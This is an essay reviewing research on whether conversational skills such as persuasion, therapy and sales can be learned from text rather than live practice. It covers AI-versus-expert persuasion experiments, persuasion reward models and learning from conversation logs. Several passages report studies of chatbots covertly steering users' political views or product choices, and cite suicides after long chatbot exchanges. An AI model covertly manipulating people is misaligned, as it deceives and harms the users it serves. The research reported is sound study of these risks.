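Teachers do get better with experience. Economists measure this by comparing the test results of a teacher's pupils with those of the same teacher's earlier classes. Tests and schools may also change from year to year, so here as well it is hard to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of experience. Earlier researchers often did so by assuming that teachers stop improving after a certain number of years, so they could not detect later improvement. In 2015 John Papay and Matthew Kraft compared several such assumptions and proposed a new method. They confirmed that teachers improve fastest in their first few years but found that improvement continues well into a career.

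How much teachers improve also depends on the school. Kraft and Papay (2014) found that over ten years, teachers in schools with strongly supportive working conditions improved 38% more than teachers in schools with weak ones, even though both groups had spent the same time teaching. Teachers may also learn more than therapists because they can see immediately when a class of thirty hasn't understood an explanation. It is much harder to observe whether pupils still understand the material a year later, and this delay affects AI tutors as well.

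People can learn a good deal about negotiation without negotiating more. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner gave management students two written cases that illustrated one bargaining strategy. All the students read the same cases, but those who compared them were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as those who studied each case separately.

In 2003, Janice Nadler, Thompson and Leaf Van Boven compared several kinds of training with just negotiating again. Students who watched a recording of skilled negotiators improved most, and comparing cases also worked well. The students who had watched the recording were the least able to explain what they had learned. They had picked up tacit knowledge from it, which premise 2 says a system can't do. But they also practised with real people before and after watching, so the experiment doesn't show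 that watching would be enough for someone who had never negotiated.

Salespeople can likewise learn from one another's calls. In an experiment that Jason Sandvik and colleagues published in 2020, some agents at a sales call centre met a randomly chosen colleague and asked for advice in a structured conversation. These agents' sales rose by more than 20% on average, and the gain lasted at least twenty weeks after the experiment ended. They had been making calls all along, so their colleagues could evidently explain something they had not learned from their own calls.

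Managers have fewer chances to learn from their biggest decisions. In *Expertise*, Jason Collins asks how many merger opportunities with clear feedback a manager is likely to get in a career. He adds that recruiters typically don't see how the people they chose turn out. They can learn even less about those they rejected.

Lie detection is an extreme case, because people seldom find out which lies they believed. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from more than 24,000 people who had tried to tell lies from truth without special aids. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and police officers and others who judge lies for a living did no better than anyone else. A detective with twenty years of interviews has had plenty of live interaction but may have learned the truth about only a fraction of what people told him.

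### Practice with a coach and a score

Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied expert performance, argued that improving at a skill depends on deliberate practice, which is different from just doing the job. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a trial of such practice for therapists, lists its elements: a sustained and systematic effort to improve, guidance from a coach, immediate feedback, and solitary repetition outside the job. A pianist practices this way by repeating one difficult passage under a teacher's direction, rather than by performing in a hotel bar every night.

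In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies and found that the amount people had practised was associated with about a quarter of the variation in their performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, 4% or 5% in education, and at most about 1% in professions. Ericsson replied that many of these studies had counted activities that don't meet his definition of deliberate practice, such as work experience and practice without a teacher. When he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies with stricter criteria in 2019, the overall share roughly doubled.

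The low figure for professions may mean that practice matters little there, or that professionals hardly ever practise in Ericsson's sense because nobody measures their results and corrects them. *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) seemed to support the second explanation. The time therapists spent improving their skills predicted patients' outcomes, while their years of experience didn't. But that analysis covered only 17 therapists, and a replication in 2022 found no relationship between time spent on learning activities and outcomes.

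A larger study is somewhat encouraging. Scott Miller, a psychologist who co-wrote it, describes an agency that deliberately built practice and support into the working week. Among more than 150 clinicians with 5,500 clients, results improved slowly but steadily over seven years, whereas Goldberg and colleagues had found a slight decline. The study had no comparison agency, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the practice.

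Feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough. The therapists in Goldberg and colleagues' study could look at their patients' scores at any time and still didn't improve on average. Similarly, Tracey and colleagues report that giving therapists feedback is associated with better results for current patients, but that nobody had shown it makes therapists better over time. A therapist can use a falling score to help one patient without learning anything that helps the next.

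Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan followed 45 trainee therapists in a 2026 study, which the psychologist Daryl Chow describes on his blog. Supervisors reviewed recordings of the trainees' sessions every week. Clients' distress fell as the trainees gained hours of experience, a small to moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but clients who came later benefited no more than earlier ones. Chow concludes that the trainees learned about particular clients rather than about therapy. Some clients may also have simply got better with time, since the study had no control group.

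Coaching has a mixed record as well. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) cite a study of 175 therapists and 6,521 clients in which client outcomes did not differ significantly between the therapists' 23 supervisors. Every therapist was supervised, so the study doesn't show that supervision is useless. In a recent persuasion experiment, even elite debaters did not improve significantly after coaching.

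### Where the comparison with machines fails

Newcomers to these jobs often become competent after few conversations, and some are as good as veterans, which suggests that they arrive already knowing most of what they need. They learned this largely through live interaction. A trainee therapist, for example, has spent more than twenty years talking with family, friends and strangers, and has felt the consequences of saying the wrong thing. A language model's prior knowledge comes mostly from text. The human evidence shows that prior knowledge is valuable, but it doesn't show that an AI system could gain enough of it from reading to start well with little live practice.

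People's failure to improve later on is an equally poor guide to how machines will learn. A veteran may stop improving because she is tired, bored or content with her results, or because she sees too few cases to notice what works. An AI salesperson need not have these limits. If it held 13,000 conversations in a day and chose at random between two openings in each, it could learn by evening which one worked better, while a human would need more than two years. One training run could then teach the better opening to every copy of the system, whereas human colleagues have to ask one another for advice.

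Simple formulas have long been better than people at learning from noisy results. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with clinicians' judgements. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think the formulas did better because they can detect weak cues and apply them the same way every time. They also describe a study in which a researcher fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' own diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it left out the clinician's inconsistency. An AI system trained only on recordings of good salespeople might therefore outperform them in some respects without making any sales calls itself.

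This advantage has limits. Kahneman and Klein note that a formula needs a reliable measure of success, many similar cases and conditions that don't change too quickly. Having many cases also doesn't shorten the wait for slow outcomes, such as whether customers cancel within a year. For decisions such as mergers, an AI manager would also have too few similar cases to learn from, because no company makes 13,000 comparable mergers.

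## Persuasion learned mostly from text

Persuasion is the strongest test of premise 2, because researchers can measure its results within minutes and compare an AI with people who persuade for a living. General-purpose language models learn about persuasion mostly from text. If a system could learn to persuade only through live practice, these models should do badly against people who have had thousands of real conversations.

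### AI against practised persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, that compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. They measured each persuader's effect as the difference from a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

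The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the researchers instructed to argue by providing information. They beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
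| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals that everyone argued for. The best performers in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000. Even so, in the first two experiments, the most persuasive human moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

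The canvassers are the most informative group for premise 2. They had watched thousands of real people agree or refuse, yet they did slightly worse than the debaters and about as well as the tournament's top performers. But their experience was in raising money, and probably in speaking rather than typing, so much of it may not have helped them argue about policy in a chat window.

The fourth experiment gave them a more familiar task. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. This is close to the case of the AI fundraiser that has read every manual but never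 asked anyone for money. However, the canvassers still had to type, and donors were giving away a small sum they had just received.

Some of the human persuaders had practised on real people before the experiments but had not learned how persuasive they were. The tournament players found out only whether they had reached the next round. Practice with so little feedback often fails to improve people, so the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

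After the coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the rise could easily be chance. AI still led by 4.1 points. Eight hours is too short to show that feedback can't teach persuasion, but the result suggests that the AI wasn't relying on a trick an expert could copy after seeing it.

### How much of the lead is speed

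The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages of roughly human length and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. These restricted systems and the coached debaters did equally well, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

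Slowing the AI reduced its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little, and participants could barely tell when a persuader made false ones.

Even if the AI is no more skilled than a champion debater and only types faster, matching skilled people is enough to cast doubt on premise 2. The slowed AI tied with elite debaters who had picked the topics, researched them and studied their opponent. The tie is still consistent with the milder claim that the last part of the skill requires live interaction. An AI that had practised on real people might have won with 50-word messages too.

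*Just the Facts* (2026) complicates the idea that AI persuades through sheer volume. In its experiments, an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, but by only 3.8 when it could not use facts. Asking the AI to be concise halved its word count and cut its claims by about a third, but didn't detectably weaken the effect.

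The two findings may still be compatible. Suppose persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, which is how Hackenburg's team plotted it. Cutting claims from 37 to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points, so cutting them by a third should cost about

4.2 × ln(1.5) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points

The conspiracy experiment would probably have missed a loss that small, because comparisons between its versions were uncertain by about four points in either direction.

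If persuasion in these conversations depends mostly on having relevant claims ready, that helps explain why reading was enough, since pretraining gives a model an enormous stock of them. The conversations may not have required much of a canvasser's ability to sense when a stranger is about to walk away. Humans who relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Arguing about policy with a stranger may therefore be unusually easy to learn from text, and success at it is weaker evidence about whether other skills, such as managing a team, can be learned the same way.

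### Training on people's reactions

An earlier study shows what a model gains when developers do train it on the results of live conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain each discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model, for nine minutes on average. The researchers then used the results to train models in two ways.

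In one, they trained two open models, a small and a large version of Meta's Llama, to imitate the AI's side of about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues. This increased the models' persuasive effect by 0.26 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The training did change the models in another way, raising the share of their claims that were accurate by almost 5 percentage points.

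The other method used a reward model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change. For each reply, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidates, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. The persuading model's weights stayed the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that this added 2.32 points to the open models' effect, which was 7.3 points without it, and about 0.63 points to the commercial models' effect, which started at 9.8 points.

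A short calculation helps explain the difference. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidate replies' true effects, and let r be the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the top-scoring reply out of 12 gains on average

gain per turn = 1.63 × r × σ

because the largest of 12 random draws lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Data on people's reactions can improve r, but they can't increase σ. If a model writes 12 versions of the same paragraph, even a perfect reward model has almost nothing to choose between. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why commercial models gained so little, since their developers' training may have made their replies more uniform. Writing more candidates doesn't help much either. With 20 replies, the number the researchers used in their last experiment, 1.63 rises only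 to 1.87.

Selecting replies by predicted outcome differs from copying successful dialogues, which reproduces whatever was common in them. For example, a polite opening might appear in 60% of both successful and failed conversations, while a certain statistic appears in 10% of the successes and 5% of the failures. A model that imitates the successes will open politely 60% of the time and use the statistic 10% of the time. It isn't trained on the failures, so it can't learn which of the two made a difference. A reward model trained on both successes and failures can learn to give the opening no weight and score replies with the statistic higher. The system will then use the statistic almost every time it appears among the candidate replies.

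Imitation is even less effective because luck affects which dialogues succeed. Some people are easy to persuade, so the AI did nothing special in many of the most successful dialogues.

The comparison was uneven, however. The reward model was trained on six times as many conversations, and the system that used it wrote and scored a dozen replies for every one it sent. The experiment shows that the reward model worked better as the researchers used it, but not how the two methods would compare with equal data and computation.

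The reward model's training data came from live conversations with GPT-4o, yet the data still helped the Llama models. One system can evidently learn from another's conversations, at least when both argue about politics with similar participants. The researchers collected data and trained only once, so it is unknown whether further rounds, using reactions to the improved systems, would have kept adding two points or soon stopped helping.

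A plain instruction was about as effective as the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of telling a model how to persuade, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence increased the effect by 2.29 points over just asking it to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views at length, and moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, both did worse than the basic request, although psychologists regard both well. Giving the model information about the individual participant increased the effect by less than half a point.

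Human reactions therefore did contribute something to the AI that later beat the debaters, because its instructions followed the strategy that had worked best on these earlier participants. Similarly, the AI in the donation experiment was told to explain what a gift would achieve, a strategy that had done well in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). That study tested how eight strategies affected both what people did and what they thought, and effects on the two can be unrelated.

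But picking one instruction out of eight requires very little information from live conversations compared with what a model learns in pretraining. It is closer to measuring a skill than to acquiring one. In the earlier study, the choice added 2.29 points, only about half of AI's lead over the debaters. It might have mattered more for the newer models, because the strongest models in the earlier study gained most from it.

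### How close these models come to text alone

None of these experiments strictly tests learning from text alone, because the post-training of commercial models includes human feedback. Post-training can greatly affect persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than they estimated a model would get from a hundred times as much pretraining computation. OpenAI had changed something in post-training, and nobody outside the company can say whether the change involved users' reactions.

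Models from different developers also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Human feedback may play some part in this, since a model that learns to write answers people like may also become more convincing.

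The open models come closer to a fair test. Hackenburg and colleagues took models that had only been pretrained and taught them to hold a conversation using 100,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of general dialogues that ChatGPT wrote. No person rated these models' replies or reacted to their arguments during training. Before any persuasion training, the two Llama models shifted people's views by an average of 7.3 points.

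In the later experiments, ordinary people managed 4.7 points and elite debaters 8.3. The comparison is rough because the issues and instructions differed and the debaters could choose what to argue about. Some human feedback also reached the open models through ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with it. Still, models that had learned almost entirely by predicting text were about as persuasive as capable people.

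Among open models given the same conversational training, persuasiveness also rose by 1.83 points with each tenfold increase in pretraining computation. If text can't supply what persuasion requires, as the strict version of premise 2 holds, a model that learns more from text shouldn't keep getting more persuasive, at least not up to the level of people who are good at it.

### Persuasion nobody asked for

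Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were being paid for it, so the persuader had little need to hold their attention. A real canvasser has to do this, because people outside a study can ignore a message or change the subject.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

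Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

It is less clear what the result implies about skill. Economic policy may hardly ever have come up, giving the covert chatbot few chances to persuade anyone. Or the chatbot may have used its chances badly, because steering a chat about something else towards politics is a different skill from arguing with someone who expects an argument. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. A developer who wanted to train covert steering on real outcomes might have to wait weeks for each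 round of results.

When Hackenburg's team surveyed participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after they had talked with a persuader, most of the effect had faded. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. AI therefore kept an advantage, but a much smaller one. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. Lasting persuasion may be a separate skill from changing someone's mind during a conversation. A reward model that predicts belief change straight after a conversation predicts only a proxy for lasting change, and training on lasting change itself would mean waiting months.

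In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies but that there is no evidence of comparable influence in the world. Persuasion is one of the few tasks where researchers can compare test results with real-world results, so he treats this as a warning about other tasks whose results are hard to check. The warning is reasonable, but human persuaders also struggle to get people's attention. If the obstacle is that few people want to discuss policy with a machine for 14 minutes, AI may not overcome it by practising on people who do.

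People who type to strangers also can't use their voices, faces or existing relationships. Speech might help human persuaders, although Hackenburg's team cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and good listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. Relationships could matter more, because a friend or a family doctor starts with trust that an AI can't get from reading. The human persuaders in these experiments didn't have that trust either.

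### Acting against one's own interest

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The second task is much narrower than persuasion in general, so these results don't refute the prediction as clearly as they may seem to. A participant gives up nothing by changing a number on a survey, and supporting a housing policy isn't against most people's interests.

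The donation experiment doesn't settle it either. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. That objection is even stronger when the amount is £1. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), chatbots covertly steered people who were choosing an e-book to receive, which is closer to a conflict of interest. But a less suitable book is a small loss, and the study compared the chatbots with a search engine rather than a trained salesperson.

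*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events are already disproving the prediction. It cites a study in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates. It also cites suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots. The debates have the same limitation as the other experiments, because participants risked nothing by changing their minds. The suicides involve the gravest harm, but individual cases can't show how much the chatbot contributed, or whether AI is better at such persuasion than a manipulative human.

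The newer experiments count more strongly against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human persuaders already perform nearly as well as possible, because the rest is unavoidable randomness, and that superhuman speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Both claims look wrong, at least for attitudes to policy, because AI beat the best humans by several points, largely by being fast.

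They also let their trained humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. Hackenburg's team disabled copying and pasting, so debaters couldn't answer with a page of prepared facts. A team of debaters with a good library of ready-made arguments might close much of the gap, but nobody has tested that against an AI yet.

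## Learning from recorded conversations

The reward model that made chatbots slightly more persuasive learned from finished conversations, so its training never had to wait for anyone to speak. Any log of past conversations has this advantage. A call centre that records 10,000 calls a day has 3.65 million after a year, and a system can train on them repeatedly, as fast as its chips allow. Because logs contain real people's reactions, they are the most direct challenge to premise 2.

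### What a log contains

A log contains the words people exchanged but often lacks an outcome, such as a sale or a rating. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied Crisis Text Line, which people in distress contact by text message. The service asks them afterwards whether the conversation helped, but only 29% of conversations get an answer, and 87% of those answers are positive. Purchases are also scarce, and they come late. In work with the Chinese retailer JD.com, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, note that it is hard to trace a sale to a particular remark.

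A transcript leaves out tone of voice and unspoken motives. It also usually ends with the conversation, so it won't show that a customer regretted the purchase a month later. Better record-keeping could fill some of these gaps, but records can't include a donor's reply to an appeal that nobody has made.

### Why discounts can look harmful

Even a log with complete outcomes can mislead a system that learns from it. Suppose a shop's salespeople talk to 100 doubtful buyers and 100 keen ones, and offer discounts mostly to the doubtful:

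| | Offered a discount | Not offered a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful buyers | 24 of 80 buy (30%) | 2 of 20 buy (10%) |
| Keen buyers | 18 of 20 buy (90%) | 64 of 80 buy (80%) |
| All buyers | 42 of 100 buy (42%) | 66 of 100 buy (66%) |

Discounts help both groups, but the totals in the bottom row make them look harmful because most of the people who got one were unlikely to buy anyway. The buyer's doubt affected both the salesperson's decision to offer a discount and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. A system that learned from the totals would stop offering discounts. A much larger log wouldn't correct this, because it would only make the same wrong estimate more precise.

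If the log records who was doubtful, the correction is easy. With a discount for everyone, 30% of the doubtful half and 90% of the keen half would buy, or 60% overall. With no discounts, 45% would buy. The discount therefore raises the purchase rate by 15 percentage points rather than lowering it by 24.

Nobody can correct for a buyer's doubt if the log doesn't record it. A language model may be able to spot doubt in a transcript when the buyer says "I'm not sure I need one", but not when the salesperson was responding to a sigh or a glance at the price tag. The signs of doubt also have to come from before the offer, because a discount can change how keen the buyer sounds.

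The same problem arises in conversations from Crisis Text Line. Counsellors tended to write more positively in conversations that people later rated as helpful, but people who are easier to help also give a counsellor more to be positive about. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil studied 4,861 counsellors who had held 1.18 million conversations in total. They measured each counsellor's habits in one half of a sample of conversations and the ratings in the other half. They also compared only counsellors working the same shift, because the service assigns people to counsellors at random within a shift. After these corrections, most of the apparent benefit of a positive tone disappeared, but longer messages and echoing the other person's words were still associated with better ratings.

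This correction depended on the random assignment, which few sales teams use. It also shows only which counsellors should get more conversations. Counsellors who write long messages may be better for some other reason, so an AI system that wrote longer messages might not improve.

Without random assignment, even a very detailed log may not be enough. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared the results of 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook with estimates that ignored the random assignment and used more than 5,000 recorded facts about each user. Both methods of correcting for who saw the adverts did badly. For one kind of outcome, the better method estimated a typical increase of 83%, and the other estimated 173%. Although adverts differ from conversations, a salesperson who decides whom to offer a discount creates the same difficulty as a platform that decides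 whom to show an advert, and usually leaves far fewer records.

### Estimating how a new system would have done

Developers would like to know how a new system would perform before it talks to anyone. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from conversations that a different system or person held. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible remark, given the conversation so far. The best-known method, importance weighting, counts a logged conversation more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce it. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight as a product over all the turns:

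weight = ∏ₜ [π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)]

where aₜ is the remark at turn t, hₜ is the situation in which the speaker made it, and the two π terms are the probabilities of that remark under the new and old policies. The new policy's estimated result is the average of weight × outcome over the whole log.

Take a new policy that offers every buyer a discount. The old salespeople made this offer to doubtful buyers with probability 0.8, so each doubtful buyer who got one has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Keen buyers who got one have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and everyone else has a weight of 0. The estimate is

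(24 × 1.25 + 18 × 5) / 200 = 60%

which matches the earlier correction. However, if the log doesn't record doubt, the salespeople seem to have offered discounts to half of all buyers at random. Every weight is then 2, and the estimate is 42 × 2 / 200 = 42%, the misleading figure from the totals. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, makes the general point that an off-policy estimate has a causal meaning only under further assumptions about what the log records.

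Importance weighting also requires some randomness in past behaviour. If the salespeople had never offered keen buyers a discount, the old probability would be zero and the log would contain no evidence about how keen buyers respond to one. Recordings of a salesperson who always follows the same script are useless for testing a different script, however many there are. Language models are easier to work with because they normally choose their words partly at random, and a developer can store the exact probabilities. For human salespeople, someone has to estimate them.

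Long conversations are the most serious difficulty, because the weights multiply. Suppose the old system chose between two remarks by tossing a coin at each of twenty turns. A standard rule of thumb divides the number of logged conversations by the average squared weight to estimate how many conversations they are worth when judging a new policy:

| How often the new system chooses the first remark | What a million logged conversations are worth |
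|---|---|
| 60% of the time | About 456,000 conversations |
| 90% of the time | About 50 conversations |
| Always | About 1 conversation |

In the last case, only about one conversation in a million contains the first remark at every turn, so the estimate depends entirely on how that conversation went. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of logged conversations needed can double with every extra turn, even with a common refinement that reduces variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) finds that other refinements are not guaranteed to improve on the basic method when conversations have a fixed length.

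These results apply to methods that treat every remark as unrelated to every other. People probably react to "a fifth off" much as they do to "20% off", and a language model can use that similarity. The persuasion reward model generalised in a similar way when it learned from one model's conversations and then helped other models. But if a system generalises wrongly to a remark that isn't in the log, the log has no data to correct the mistake.

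Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system from a fixed log, can make such mistakes worse. The system estimates how well each possible reply would turn out and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its estimates for replies outside the log are guesses, so it tends to pick the reply it has overestimated most. A real customer would soon expose the error. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early dialogue system that reduced this problem by choosing only among replies that a language model scored as natural. The system learned to sell from recorded bargaining over Craigslist adverts. Against five programmed buyers, its three versions closed between 80% and 89% of deals, compared with 33% for the language model alone. Sixteen people also rated one version as more coherent and human-like than two alternatives, but the study tested whether it got good prices only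 with the programmed buyers.

### Predicting reactions to an unfamiliar persuader

The theory leaves open how much is lost in practice when the persuader changes. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, tested this with a phone game in which a bot plays a travel agent. In each of ten rounds, the bot has seven scored reviews of a hotel and shows the player the text of one. The player then decides whether to go, and scores a point for choosing a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. The bot's goal is always to get the player to go. The 245 players made 87,204 decisions.

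One group of 210 players faced six bots, and a separate group of 35 faced six different ones. For instance, one bot in the first set always showed the best review, while one in the second set did so only if the player had accepted its previous offer. A model trained only on the first group correctly predicted 82.6% of the second group's decisions. Predicting whatever most players had done after seeing the same review was correct 77.4% of the time.

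Shapira and colleagues trained models on just 34 players at a time to isolate the effect of changing bots. Changing the bots lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, from 81.8% when the players had faced the same bots as the people in the test to 80.2% when they had faced the other set. In this game, data from the 210 players who had faced the other set was more useful than data from 34 players who had faced the same bots as the test group.

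Adding simulated players to the training data raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6%. On the 15% of decisions that were hardest for the original model, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.8%. Training on simulated players alone gave 78.6%. Elsewhere in the study, doubling the number of players by adding simulated ones brought about 30% of the improvement that adding as many real people would have.

The game was easier than most persuasion, though. Both sets of bots chose from the same reviews, so the model never had to predict a reaction to a new argument, and players could only accept or decline. Predicting players' choices is also a different task from finding words that would change them.

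### Learning what an expert would ask

A system can avoid some of these problems by learning from what experts did next instead of predicting how people would react. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train language models to question patients about their symptoms. Their dataset contained 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients, of which they set aside 400 for testing.

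For each point in a conversation, another language model read the rest of the transcript and listed the important facts that the pharmacist later found out. The model in training then wrote its own next question. It earned full marks for asking about one of those facts, half marks for a question that was relevant but imprecise, and nothing for an irrelevant one. It also had to decide whether to continue, and a wrong decision cancelled the marks for the question. No patient had to answer, because the reward was based on what the pharmacist had asked.

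In the test conversations, the smaller of two models asked a precisely targeted question 41% of the time, up from 13% before training. When the pharmacist had nothing left to find out, it correctly stopped 93% of the time, up from 16%. Training the same model to imitate the pharmacists' exact words instead gave rates of 8% and 74%, respectively. Unlike imitation, the reward allowed for the fact that two good pharmacists may ask the same questions in a different order.

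Wei's team then trained a larger model on over a hundred times as much data and put it into a live service that recommends non-prescription medicines. During a four-week trial, some users got this model and others got its predecessor. The new model gathered complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good. Its conversations led to purchases at 1.87 times the rate of a parallel service staffed by people, but that figure came from historical data, so the two services may have had different customers. A purchase also doesn't show that the medicine was the right one.

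This is still a strong result for recorded data, since the model learned to question patients without practising on any. But its reward depended on the pharmacists' choices. They usually finished in three to five turns, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned to favour short conversations too. If pharmacists often forgot to ask about allergies, the model would get little reward for asking about them.

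### Learning from users' complaints

Chatbot logs rarely record a sale or involve an expert, but users often say what was wrong with an answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that other researchers have used to build simulated users. About 27% of users' messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the reply, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

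Jin's team had a version of Meta's open Llama model rewrite unsatisfactory replies using what the user said next, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. In tests on other users' conversations, an OpenAI model preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's originals 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. When the model wrote its training rewrites without seeing the users' complaints, the figure was 46.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on real users' requests, and about six percentage points came from showing the model the complaints.

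The raw log was much less useful. In another comparison, training on unfiltered rewrites raised scores by 2.5 points, while training on them after removing low-quality examples raised scores by 23.4 points. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten.

The training conversations were only partly real, because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones that Llama wrote to fit the surrounding messages. They did this to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing. As a result, when a user complains in the training data, the complaint follows a reply that the user never saw. The method still worked, perhaps because a request such as "add some numbers" makes sense after many different answers.

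In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on WildChat without any rewriting. They compared how likely a model was to write each word of a logged reply before and after seeing the user's next message. If the user complains that the answer was too long, the padding becomes less likely, and training steers the model away from it. The replies were written by older models. Correcting for this properly requires those models' probabilities, which the log doesn't include, so they used a biased approximation. Training on 14,000 conversations still improved one model on every benchmark. A smaller model improved on some but got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding problems.

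Complaints are useful because a system can learn from them what the person wanted. A user who gets an overly long answer has good reason to say so, whereas a donor who finds an appeal pushy may hang up without explaining. A system may therefore learn to be a better assistant from logs of complaints more easily than it could learn to be a better fundraiser.

### How often a log needs refreshing

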